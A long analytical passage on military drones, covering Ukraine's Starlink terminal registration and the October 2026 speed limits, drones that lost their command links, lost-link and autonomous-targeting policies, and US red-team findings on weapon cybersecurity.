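Some friendly terminals had to wait for access. At first the list changed only once a day, according to Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked*, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine told people whose terminals were not yet working to allow up to 48 hours. The delay is another example of the always/never problem. If an army registers 98 percent of its 10,000 terminals before the deadline, the other 200 lose contact just as the enemy's do. A unit that loses its terminal to shelling on Monday may receive a replacement that evening but be unable to use it until Wednesday. The ministry was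 working on submitting data in real time, which would shorten the wait but also leave less time to check each application.

### What the register checks

A register authenticates the terminal, but it does not establish who is holding it or whether an order sent through it is genuine. Verifying the order requires message authentication of the kind MAVLink signing provides.

If Russian soldiers capture a registered terminal, it will work until a Ukrainian reports the loss and SpaceX removes the terminal from the list. Registration by a proxy, someone who lists a terminal for another person to use, causes a similar problem. UNN reported that Fedorov told soldiers they need not enter their own terminals in a unit's inventory or hand over account data. That was sensible, because many units used terminals that volunteers had bought, and formal transfers would have taken weeks. But it means that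 the list may not reliably show who is using an approved terminal.

Ukraine could reduce this risk by checking applicants' identities and periodically asking them to confirm that they still have their terminals. SpaceX can also compare a terminal's location with its registration. If a terminal registered to a bakery in Lviv appears behind Russian lines, the company has good reason to disconnect it, but location is much weaker evidence near a moving front.

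The speed limit applies no matter who is using a terminal, so a terminal approved by mistake could not guide a fast drone, though it could still serve a Russian headquarters. The limit would also stop a Ukrainian drone that lost its exemption.

### The speed limits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, Starlink terminals on Ukrainian drones began losing their connection above 160 kilometres an hour. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Zelensky, was one of the first to report it, in Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). Meduza wrote that the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour the next day before rising again. Zelensky later said it ranged from 130 to 161 on different parts of the front.

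Commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions. Ukrainian officials told Reuters that the limits complicated strikes in occupied territory and slowed the interceptor drones used against Shaheds. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, so an interceptor limited to 160 cannot catch one from behind. These claims come from one side in the war, but the speeds make the claim about interceptors credible.

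The US government was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop its attacks on Russian oil refineries, which President Trump blamed for high energy prices. Two US officials and a Western official said the order to slow the service came from inside the White House, but did not say who had given it (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). A senior US official said the president had never made such a request, which left open whether someone else in the White House had. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so the military or the president decides on any limits.

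Five days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown and had discussed it with Trump beforehand. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Daily Maverick's *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military, WSJ reports* (2026). However, people familiar with the matter also named Musk in CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*.

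Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said on 20 October that Washington had not ordered any speed limits and that the provider could set them under its terms of service. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had already said that Ukraine's terminals had no access to the military package at that point. h.ua reported both statements in *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026) ("Starshield speed limit disrupted Ukrainian drones and communications at the front").

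Zelensky announced on 24 October that speeds were back where they needed to be, according to an AP report in Newsday, *Ukraine's Starlink satellite speeds restored after a week of front-line disruption* (2026). The same day, Musk gave a new explanation, writing that Ukraine had broken the terms of the commercial service by using it for offensive strikes and that SpaceX had closed the loophole. Zoria (2026) noted in *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* that Musk had earlier said the government decides such limits. Ukrainian officials rejected Musk's accusation, ABC News reported in *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026).

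Musk said that the commercial service was for "civilian or defensive use". But *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the published terms, which say that Starlink is not intended for use with "offensive or defensive weaponry". An interceptor that destroys a Shahed over Kyiv and a drone that hits a Russian depot are both outside that intended use. SpaceX had known for years that Ukraine was controlling armed drones through its network, so the terms were a poor guide to what the company would allow.

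Musk's two explanations are hard to reconcile. If the terminals were on Starshield, the decision was by his own account the government's, while if they were on the commercial service, SpaceX could apply its own rules without an order. Somebody may have removed Ukraine's terminals from the military package, so that the limit for ordinary terminals applied to them. That would fit Rubio's statement and the first threshold, but only the records of SpaceX and the Pentagon could confirm it.

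Those records may stay closed because the Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate the disruption, calling it a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force (ABC News, *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine*, 2026). Two Democratic senators, Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons, then gave Musk until 30 November to confirm that SpaceX had kept its records (YAC News, *Senate Democrats demand Elon Musk preserve SpaceX records*, 2026).

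It is also uncertain whether the limits have ended. On 25 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that a Ukrainian representative had said they were still in place (*Представитель Украины заявил о сохранении ограничений на работу Starshield* (2026), "Ukrainian representative says limits on Starshield persist"). That conflicts with Zelensky's announcement a month earlier, unless some limits remained or returned.

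### Who should own the link

SpaceX can prevent orders from reaching a Ukrainian drone, though it cannot order one to attack. This gives SpaceX, or whoever can instruct it, part of the power to stop a weapon. Blocking orders is a dangerous way to stop a weapon, because the operator of a drone already in the air can no longer call it back.

Starlink's owner also decides where weapons that rely on the network can receive orders. Zelensky said that Ukraine had sought American approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink for defence over Russian territory (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*). Four years after the dispute over Crimea, Ukraine still needed outside permission to steer its drones over Russian territory through Starlink.

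Still, Ukraine was right to use Starlink in 2022 and would be unwise to give it up now. No other available network offered similar capacity with so little delay, and the alternative for many units was a radio link that Russia could jam every day. Ten days of speed limits and a few hours of outage are a small loss compared with four years of working communications. The objection is strongest for operations that the company or Washington dislikes, because the link is most likely to fail when Ukraine and its supplier disagree.

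Government ownership would not by itself remove that problem. Starshield, the obvious government-controlled alternative, still uses the Starlink network as its backbone, although the Pentagon is its biggest customer and has bought some satellites of its own. If the officials who blamed the White House are right, Ukraine lost service in October because a government had control. For a country that relies on someone else's satellite link, it matters more whether the owner shares its aims than whether the owner is a company or a state.

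Russia is building its own network, Rassvet, partly for the command vehicles of its Iskander missiles. Ukraine has named 49 Russian and Belarusian firms behind the project (Katola, 2026, *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off*). The European Union ordered IRIS², a government-backed network, in December 2024 and planned full service for about 2030, too late for this stage of the war. The French and British governments hold shares in the company that owns OneWeb, Europe's existing low-orbit network. OneWeb has only about 650 satellites and far less capacity than Starlink.

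In the meantime, Ukraine can spread its traffic over links with different owners and reserve Starlink for tasks no other link can handle. It could also ask for a contract that requires notice before any change of service. SpaceX or Washington could still withdraw the link, but even a day's warning in October would have let commanders save some of the drones they lost on the ground.

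## Drones that lost contact with their operators

When a satellite company or an enemy jammer cuts a drone's command link in flight, what the drone does next depends on instructions its owner gave it before take-off. Three incidents with large military drones show how such instructions have worked in practice. The US Navy blamed software for one. The causes of the other two are not public, and nobody has shown that an enemy was responsible for any of the three.

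### A Reaper over Afghanistan, September 2009

Early on 13 September 2009, an American crew lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone was heading out of the country when a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures to down the MQ-9" over a remote part of the north, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. The Reaper hit a mountainside, and the Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries or property damage.

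This announcement left out most of what happened. Nearly a year later, Air & Space Forces Magazine summarised a New York Times report based on Pentagon documents disclosed by WikiLeaks. The Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan. Controllers in the United States tried repeatedly to regain control, and when they failed, an F-15E fighter from Bagram Airfield shot the drone down with a missile before it reached the border.

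The Air Force gave no cause, saying only that a board would investigate, and did not say what the Reaper should have done after losing contact. A return to base seems likely, because two Air Force reports from the same year specifically mention that a drone did not come back. Both concerned the Predator, an older and smaller armed drone. One Predator crashed on 20 April with a Hellfire missile on board, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Another disappeared on 13 May after it lost its downlink, and nobody had found a crash site by late September, when the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) appeared.

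Whatever the plan was, the Reaper in effect kept flying without orders. A fighter could stop it because the drone held a steady course and the Americans had a large air base in the country. If the drone had reached Tajikistan, they would have had to either leave it, armed, in foreign airspace or send a fighter in after it.

### A Fire Scout near Washington, August 2010

The Fire Scout is an unmanned helicopter that the US Navy was testing for surveillance at Patuxent River in Maryland. On 2 August 2010, ground operators lost contact with one about 75 minutes after take-off. A program should then have made it return to the airfield immediately and land. "That did not happen as planned," Navy commander Danny Hernandez told the New York Times, according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

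The helicopter instead flew 23 miles north-northwest and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. A Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles from Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. It was flying at 2,000 feet. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* found no reports of conflicts with crewed aircraft.

The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station, then landed the helicopter at a Navy airfield. The helicopter could evidently still receive orders. A spare station is an inexpensive precaution, but it doesn't work if an army gives each drone's key to only one station.

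The Navy told FlightGlobal that it had found a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) described a software error combined with an unfortunate action by a user. Such combinations are common in accidents and hard to catch in testing, because each part may be harmless alone.

Press accounts disagreed even about what the helicopter was programmed to do if it lost contact. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) reported that it was supposed to circle, while Flying reported that it was supposed to land. The Navy's description deserves more weight, but the confusion matters because a predictable response helps air traffic controllers only if they know what to expect.

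The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts, said it had corrected the software, and planned to resume flights on 20 September in Yuma, Arizona, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010). Moving the flights to the desert was probably more dependable than the software fix, because distance from a capital city protects people even if the software fails again.

### An Okhotnik over Donetsk, October 2024

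The S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter") is a Russian stealth attack drone about the size of a fighter. Russia had reportedly built only two prototypes. On 5 October 2024, one of them flew west over the front line near the Ukrainian-held city of Kostiantynivka, and a Russian fighter shot it down with a short-range missile, according to The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024), which drew on video posted online.

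Early reports were wrong about who had fired. According to ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east*, a Ukrainian official said that day that Ukrainian forces had downed a Russian bomber. Many outlets then identified the attacker as a Russian Su-57 stealth fighter, but Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, could not confirm this from the video.

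The British Ministry of Defence thought Russia had probably lost control of the drone and destroyed it to prevent its capture, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s stealth drone program suffers major setback due to costly friendly fire*. Britain supports Ukraine, but the video fits the ministry's assessment well. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims* gives a more detailed account, based on unconfirmed reports, in which a malfunction broke the drone's contact with its ground operator during a trial flight with a Su-57 from Akhtubinsk, an air base about 600 kilometres from the front. RAND's *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* (2024) called the discussion of how Moscow lost control speculation. Russia has not published what the drone was meant to do if it lost contact, but it is very unlikely that the plan was to fly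 on into Ukrainian-held territory.

The missile brought the drone down but did not protect its secrets, because Ukrainian forces soon removed large, fairly intact pieces. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi told the BBC that the wreck might show whether the Okhotnik had its own radar for finding targets or carried weapons already loaded with coordinates. He judged from photographs alone that its stealth was limited, because radar could pick up the round engine nozzle and the many rivets (*Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*).

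In each incident, people had a second way to stop the aircraft, either a fighter within reach or a spare ground station. No air force can send a fighter after every cheap drone that loses contact, so for most drones the only remaining control is the instructions loaded before take-off.

### Return, circle, land, self-destruct or continue

Returning to base saves the aircraft and keeps its secrets from the enemy. The drone needs an accurate position to find its way back, so it may fail to return if the enemy is also spoofing satellite navigation. It also needs enough fuel, which means about half its supply if it loses contact at the far end of its route. A one-way attack drone such as a Shahed or LUCAS usually doesn't have that much left at that point.

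Circling suits short interruptions, because a drone that waits a few minutes may regain contact and finish its mission. But a drone circling over enemy territory is an easy target. It also needs an instruction for when fuel runs low, or it will come down wherever it runs out.

Landing at once is often the best choice for a small drone that has lost contact, but only over ground its owner holds, and a larger drone such as the Reaper also needs a runway.

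Self-destruction protects secrets, but like erasing keys, it is risky if brief jamming can trigger it. The wreck may also fall on people, and once a drone has lost contact, its operators can't check for a village below before it destroys itself. A crew that still has control can choose better. In June 2020 a Reaper over Africa developed a severe fuel leak, and commanders had its crew crash it into the ground as hard as possible so that nobody could recover it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Crew Ordered to Crash MQ-9 in Africa in June 2020*.

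The remaining option is for the drone to continue its mission. Jamming the command link then gains the enemy very little, but the owner can no longer call off the attack.

Designers often combine these responses. A drone might continue its mission for the first 30 seconds without contact, then circle for five minutes and fly home. The order of responses should depend on where the drone is and what it carries. Continuing without a link is of little use for an unarmed surveillance drone if nobody can see its pictures, though it could record them and bring them back.

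### The price of a harmless response

If a drone responds to lost contact in any harmless way, such as returning home, an enemy can stop its attack by jamming the link. If it continues the attack instead, its commander can no longer recall it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the size of the problem. Suppose an army launches 100 attack missions and the enemy jams 40 of them. Commanders cancel 2 percent of orders after launch, perhaps because civilians have arrived or the target has left. If jammed drones return, the army loses 40 missions. If they continue, they carry out all 40, including on average

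40 × 0.02 = 0.8 cancelled attacks

Commanders still wanted the other 39.2 attacks, so the army gets 49 attacks it wanted for each cancelled one that goes ahead. Letting the drones continue makes sense only if the army considers one wrongful attack less bad than losing 49 rightful ones.

That ratio depends on how often commanders cancel orders, not on the amount of jamming. With only 10 jammed missions, the figures would be 0.2 and 9.8, which is still one to 49. If commanders cancelled 10 percent of orders, there would be only nine wanted attacks for each cancelled one, and returning would look much more attractive.

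The example makes both policies look better than they are. If jammed drones return home, an enemy who learns this will probably buy more jammers, and if he jams 80 missions, the army loses all 80. Cancellations also tend to come all at once, which makes continuing more dangerous. Suppose the army launches 100 missions every day, and the 2 percent that are cancelled all fall on one day in 50, when the government agrees to a ceasefire. Jammed drones still carry out an average of 0.8 cancelled attacks a day, but all 40 happen on the day of the ceasefire and could restart the war.

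The risk of continuing also depends on when the drone loses contact. If cancellations are spread evenly over a one-hour flight, commanders cancel only about one order in 6,000 during the last 30 seconds. Many armed forces would accept the risk of continuing after losing contact that late, which is far smaller than the risk of continuing for an hour.

### How jamming encourages onboard guidance in Ukraine

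Small attack drones in Ukraine tend to lose contact near the target, because defenders put jammers close to what they are protecting and a diving drone may lose its line of sight to the operator. Returning at that point would waste the flight, and many of these drones are built for only one trip.

Terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon over the last part of its flight, lets a drone continue its attack after losing contact with its operator. The operator marks a target while the link still works, and the drone then follows it with its own camera. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that onboard target recognition lets a drone lock on from up to two kilometres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 72 seconds. If the enemy jams the link immediately after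 lock-on, nobody can call the drone back during that time, but a person chose the target little more than a minute before the strike.

The technology is spreading on both sides. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use an autonomous drone model made by the entrepreneur Yaroslav Azhnyuk's firms. Azhnyuk told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but this is a manufacturer's claim rather than a test result. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) ("Without GPS and constant communication") makes the more modest claim that AI helps with navigation and target recognition under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

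Automation may extend beyond terminal guidance. If defenders jam farther out, the drone loses contact before its operator has seen a target to lock on to, so the software has to find the target as well as follow it. Ukrainian investigators say wreckage from Zaporizhzhia and several other attacks proves that Russia already lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) ("Russia is testing fully AI-controlled attack drones, Ukraine believes").

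Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the Center for Naval Analyses, pointed out in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that a drone searching for targets on its own would base its strike decisions solely on the data stored on it, which is a problem when battlefield conditions change quickly. A pilot with a working video link would notice that an ambulance had pulled up beside the target, but software trained to recognise tanks may have no category for ambulances.

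### Limits on area, time and target

Even if an owner will not be able to recall a drone, they can decide beforehand where it may attack, for how long, and what kinds of target it may choose. A recent test in Sweden illustrates these limits.

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snowy test range, detected several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, then flew to it and dropped an explosive on it. The software came from the Swedish company Scaleout and the drone from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. People defined the mission, set its parameters and launched the drone. A pilot stood by throughout but did not intervene, according to the Ukrainian site Internetua's summary of a September TechRadar article. The original article, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), adds in its headline that the drone relied on "a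 human-drawn map".

"NATO-backed" means that NATO supports Scaleout as a company, not that it ran or approved the strike. NATO chose Scaleout in February 2025 for its innovation accelerator, a programme that supports young companies. Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) mentions the selection.

The accounts of the test also differ. In the press version, the drone and pilot had a working link the whole time. Scaleout's own February article, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), describes a flight with no operator or network connection, a different model of drone and different kinds of target vehicle. The two may describe different flights at the same event. Scaleout's article is also promotional. It places the flight "deep in the Swedish arctic", but names a test site in Karlskoga, about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle. BAE's press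 release about the event did not mention a strike.

If the press account is right, the test was sensibly cautious, but it didn't show how the drone would behave under jamming. It was also a single reported success, and a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding in a single test. The test is reasonable evidence that a small drone can choose among a few vehicles on a closed range, but it provides almost no evidence about how the drone would perform on a road with civilian traffic.

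**Area.** The most natural way to confine a drone is for people to draw its area on a map, and armies are trying similar methods elsewhere. In June 2026 the Australian Department of Defence (2026) described an exercise in England in which soldiers from three countries programmed drones to fly to a location, divide up the sector and identify targets in woodland.

As at a national border, the drone has to allow for its own position error, and in a small area this rules out much of the space. If a commander allows attacks inside a square ten kilometres on each side, a drone with an error of two kilometres has to keep its attacks at least two kilometres from every edge. That leaves a square six kilometres on each side, or 36 percent of the area. An error of four kilometres leaves only 4 percent. A drone that ignores its own error can attack outside the permitted square while its map shows the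 attack inside it.

A time limit is easier to enforce, because the drone needs only a clock and no outside signal. It also solves much of the problem of stopping jammed drones when a ceasefire starts. If every attack order expires 30 minutes after launch and the ceasefire is announced an hour ahead, even jammed drones will stop in time, provided that nobody launches more in the last 30 minutes. A sudden change, such as a school bus entering the area, can still come too late for anyone to stop the attack.

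Owners can also start the time limit at the last authenticated contact instead of at launch. A drone might be allowed to continue for five minutes without its operator and then have to turn back. The enemy would have to jam it for the full five minutes to defeat the mission, and the operator would be unable to recall it for at most that long before it turned back on its own. The right limit depends on the flight, since five minutes is plenty for a drone on its final approach but very little for one that must cross a wide belt of jamming.

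People can name an individual target or only a type of target. US policy draws a similar line for semi-autonomous weapons, which may not select new targets after losing communications. The Swedish drone worked from target types and priorities. Scaleout says its system can switch targets during a flight if a more important one comes into view. That makes it more useful in battle, but the people who launched it know only what it might attack.

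Limiting a drone to one type of target can still leave it too many possible targets. Ukrainian and Russian forces both use vehicles of Soviet design, and software that recognises a vehicle's model may not be able to tell which side it belongs to. Bad weather makes recognition harder, and Scaleout acknowledged that heavy fog had challenged its software. The oil tanks at Rēzekne may have matched the permitted target type despite being in the wrong country. A drone should therefore attack only if it can confirm that all of its limits are met.

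These limits are also software and can fail, as the Fire Scout's programmed return did. Designers can separate the program that enforces the boundary and the time limit from the one that recognises targets, so that misidentifying a vehicle cannot extend either limit. They also need to authenticate the mission file before launch, because an enemy who altered its map could misdirect the drone without touching the command link, and the owner could not send a corrected map after losing contact.

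## What testers found when they attacked American weapons

Limits on area, time and target protect people only if nobody can tamper with the software that enforces them. The US military has red teams attack its weapons during development to look for weaknesses that would allow such tampering. Most of the results are secret, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a summary in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). According to the report, testers routinely found mission-critical weaknesses, which could stop a weapon from doing its job, in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017.

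### How GAO reached its finding

GAO relied on the Pentagon's test reports on selected weapons rather than attacking any itself. Its auditors also interviewed officials from the military's test organisations, the National Security Agency and the offices in charge of nine major weapon programmes. They chose the nine to cover every service and to include weapons with many connections to other systems. Because the offices were hand-picked, their answers can illustrate attitudes in the Pentagon but cannot show how common those attitudes are. The finding about nearly all weapons comes from the tests, and the Pentagon's own test office had reached much the same conclusion in its annual report for 2017.

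GAO named none of the weapons and deliberately kept some details vague, and the Pentagon reviewed the text before publication. GAO's definition of a weapon system includes radios and satellites as well as aircraft, ships and combat vehicles, so a reader usually cannot tell what kind of equipment the testers took over. GAO gave no separate results for autonomous weapons. Each finding describes a weapon as it was when tested, and its makers may have fixed the weakness before it entered service.

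### Full control within a day

In one test, two people gained access to a weapon system within an hour and full control of it within a day. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy could spend months or years trying. That is true of a warship that will serve for decades. Time matters more for a small drone that flies for half an hour. An enemy who needs a day to take control of it cannot do so in flight unless he has already worked out how to do it on a captured drone of the same type.

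Another weapon system kept out remote attackers but not insiders or "near-siders". An insider has permission to use the system, while a near-sider does not but can physically reach part of it, as a visitor touring a ship can. Anyone who finds a crashed drone becomes a near-sider and may be able to extract secrets from it, even if the drone resists every attack by radio.

One team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens live and manipulate the system. Another displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams were able to copy, change or delete data.

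Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as badly managed passwords and unencrypted messages inside the system. The remedies are well known, and some of the weapons already had them, but they did not work properly. One programme office had received a list of 20 weaknesses from an earlier test but had corrected only one, and the testers used the same weaknesses to take control again. Officials said that they had identified a solution but that it had not reached the system because of an error by the contractor.

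### Attacks that nobody noticed

One red team worked inside a system undetected for several weeks. Another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made itself conspicuous. On one system the alarm worked correctly, but it showed red so often that the operators had learned to ignore it. When testers forced a different system to restart, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

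Operators who do not know they have lost control will not try to regain it. In 2010, the Fire Scout's crew could switch to a spare ground station because they knew they had lost contact. If an intruder had kept the original station's screens looking normal, the crew would have had no reason to switch.

Noticing an attack was not always enough, either. In one test, the operators saw the intrusion and tried to block it, but the red team easily got round their measures. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the system.

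### Officials who called the tests unrealistic

Many programme officials told GAO that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never had a cybersecurity test. They based this on the protections they had installed. Other officials doubted their test results because the testers had more access and more information about the design than an enemy would have.

The testers and the National Security Agency rejected this objection. They said that a real enemy does not have to finish in two weeks or stay within a test budget, and that the extra information makes up for some of that difference. They have the better argument, particularly for drones. An army that loses drones every week has to assume that the enemy knows their design, because the enemy has probably taken several apart.

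The officials had a point about what the results mean. Testers who start with an insider's access can show what a disloyal technician could do, but their success is little evidence of how likely an enemy is to recruit one. Commanders need to know both to decide whether to spend money on better software or on screening staff.

### What a red team can establish

A successful attack proves that someone with the testers' starting access can get in, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that a weapon is secure. Most of the tests GAO examined lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Another team could not attack a contractor's company network, even though the weapon depended on it. Some teams had to simulate the weapon's connections to other systems, and none of the tests covered the risk from counterfeit parts.

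Testers with so little time look for the easiest way in and do not try to list every weakness. Sending in a second team can give a rough idea of how many remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first team finds 12 weaknesses and the second finds 10, and that six appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's 12. If it found half of all the weaknesses, the total is

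12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams have found 16 different weaknesses, so about four remain.

This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find, and neither is likely. If both teams look for the easiest way in, they will find many of the same weaknesses, and the estimate will be too low. The weaknesses they miss will also tend to be harder to find, but a patient enemy has time to look for them.

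Red teams are therefore better at finding faults to repair than at certifying that a weapon is safe. Ruling out a whole class of errors takes a different method, such as formal verification, which engineers used alongside a red team on the Little Bird, an American helicopter.

### Newer results from the Pentagon's test office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons sent to troops without proper testing. It checks the armed services' test plans, evaluates the results and reports them to Congress.

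DOT&E's later reports show that the problem continued after 2018, though they do not repeat GAO's survey. In its report for the 2022 fiscal year, DOT&E wrote that a lack of money and staff still limited the Pentagon's ability to test against attackers as capable as a foreign state. The following year, according to DOT&E, relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio caused critical disruptions to missions. That result is worrying because unmanned vehicles depend on radio for their orders.

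The latest figures are better. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated six of the 12 systems it could assess as survivable, compared with 40 of 132 (30 percent) over the previous nine years. The other six fell short wholly or partly, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack. These figures are not directly comparable with GAO's, because survivability also includes resistance to missiles and other physical threats. With only 12 systems, the improvement could also be luck. If each had a 30 percent chance of passing, six or more would pass about one time in eight.

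DOT&E also runs a programme of cyberattacks during military exercises, with more than 70 events in the 2025 fiscal year. It observed that red teams are finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. The defences may have improved, but the red teams may also be short of people and tools, since the same report calls for more resources for them.

Physical access remains a problem. The programme sent teams to test the security of military buildings nine times, and at several sites they found weaknesses that gave access to the computers inside. GAO's near-siders were still getting in seven years later, though here the targets were buildings and networks, not weapons.

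Testing also remains limited. DOT&E judged the testing fully adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, and the shortcomings it listed included networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers. It also said the Pentagon still lacks the means to test unmanned systems properly. It wants ranges where many unmanned vehicles can operate together safely, and realistic simulations for testing autonomous ones. The survivability figures combine all kinds of systems, so they cannot show whether autonomous weapons do better or worse than the rest.

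### Cuts to the office

In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. The order reduced the office's civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Members of Congress who oppose the cuts say they reduced the budget by almost 80 percent, in a letter of 12 August 2026 published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

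Some of the posts have since been restored. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 civilian posts in January 2026. The cyber programme fell from ten posts to five and then recovered to nine, so it has done better than the office as a whole. It also pays for red teams and analysts who work elsewhere and are not included in the count.

Besides cutting staff, Hegseth's order stopped the work of an outside research institute that managed the office's test data, and officials lost access to the data for about two months. They told GAO that they now had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. The officials had just lost most of their colleagues and had an interest in saying this, but GAO itself concluded that the office's capacity had fallen. No public evidence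 links the cuts to a specific fault in any weapon.

The office also oversaw fewer programmes, down from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. That drop overstates the loss of scrutiny, because some programmes had ended and others had merged. A bigger gap may be the Pentagon's fast-track route for new weapons, which skips some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route. The armed services can still test the others themselves, but they also want those weapons in service quickly.

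In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for improving weapons testing, such as involving testers when a programme is first planned. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, according to GAO. In their letter eight months later, members of Congress complained that the Pentagon had carried out none of the recommendations.

The same letter said that by 31 July 2026 all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. Those reports are the main public source on how American weapons perform under attack. Without them, outsiders would have to rely on GAO, leaks and the manufacturers.

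### An attack on the suppliers of Russian drone software

Tests show what an attacker could do, but public accounts of wartime intrusions into drone systems are rare. One came from Russia in July 2025, when a volunteer group that modifies Chinese DJI consumer drones for the Russian army announced on Telegram that hackers had broken into its servers. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reported the announcement.

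The group's software, 1001, replaces a drone's built-in software, or firmware. It removes the manufacturer's limits on flight and makes the drone more resistant to GPS spoofing. Soldiers cannot download it themselves, so service centres install it from special laptops, which receive new versions from the group's servers. The hackers displayed false messages on those laptops and then shut down the distribution system. The group told the centres to stop using the laptops until further notice.

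Nobody has shown that the hackers took control of any drone. The group at first called the risk of malicious code in its software "extremely low", and later said it had checked the versions installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. These statements are weaker evidence than its admission that the servers went down, because the group had customers to reassure.

The shutdown's military effect is uncertain. Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, estimated from the group's claims that it had been modifying 500 to 560 drones a day. At that rate, a week's pause would have delayed up to about 3,900 drones. But outsiders cannot verify the group's numbers, and The Record later described the shutdown as brief. Drones that already had the software could keep flying, and other modified software was available.

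No one claimed responsibility. Shakirov thought Ukrainian intelligence was a reasonable guess, partly because it had claimed an attack on a similar Russian project in February 2024, but he called this speculation.

The incident matters mostly because the hackers came close to being able to put the same flaw in every drone with a single update, the danger Scharre describes. By the end of May 2025 the Russian group claimed to have modified 250,000 drones, all supplied through the same servers. The standard protection is for developers to sign each new version digitally with a private key that they keep away from the distribution servers. A hacker who controls the servers can then stop updates but cannot replace them. It is not publicly known whether the group used signatures.

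### AI in attack and repair

Attackers can use AI too, and American testers are not yet fully prepared to imitate them. In its 2025 report, DOT&E wrote that cyber test teams need more expertise in several technologies, including AI-based attack and defence, if the Pentagon is to defend itself better against advanced foreign states. But GAO's testers often needed only basic tools, so many weapons of that period would have been vulnerable even to attackers without AI.

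Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before an enemy does. DOT&E reports that its cyber programme joined an event at a Navy research centre in October 2024 that matched attacking AI tools against defending ones, and that it plans to give red teams AI-enhanced tools. Neither the event nor the plan is evidence that AI has repaired a weapon in service.

Finding weaknesses faster will not help much if nobody repairs them. The programme office that corrected one of 20 weaknesses already had a list of them all. If AI lengthened such a list to 200 and the office still corrected only 5 percent, 190 known weaknesses would remain, and an enemy would have good reason to steal the list. AI that also writes the repairs could be more useful, but engineers would still have to check that each repair does not interfere with the flight controls or weapon release, then install it on every copy of the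 system, including those in storage or at sea.

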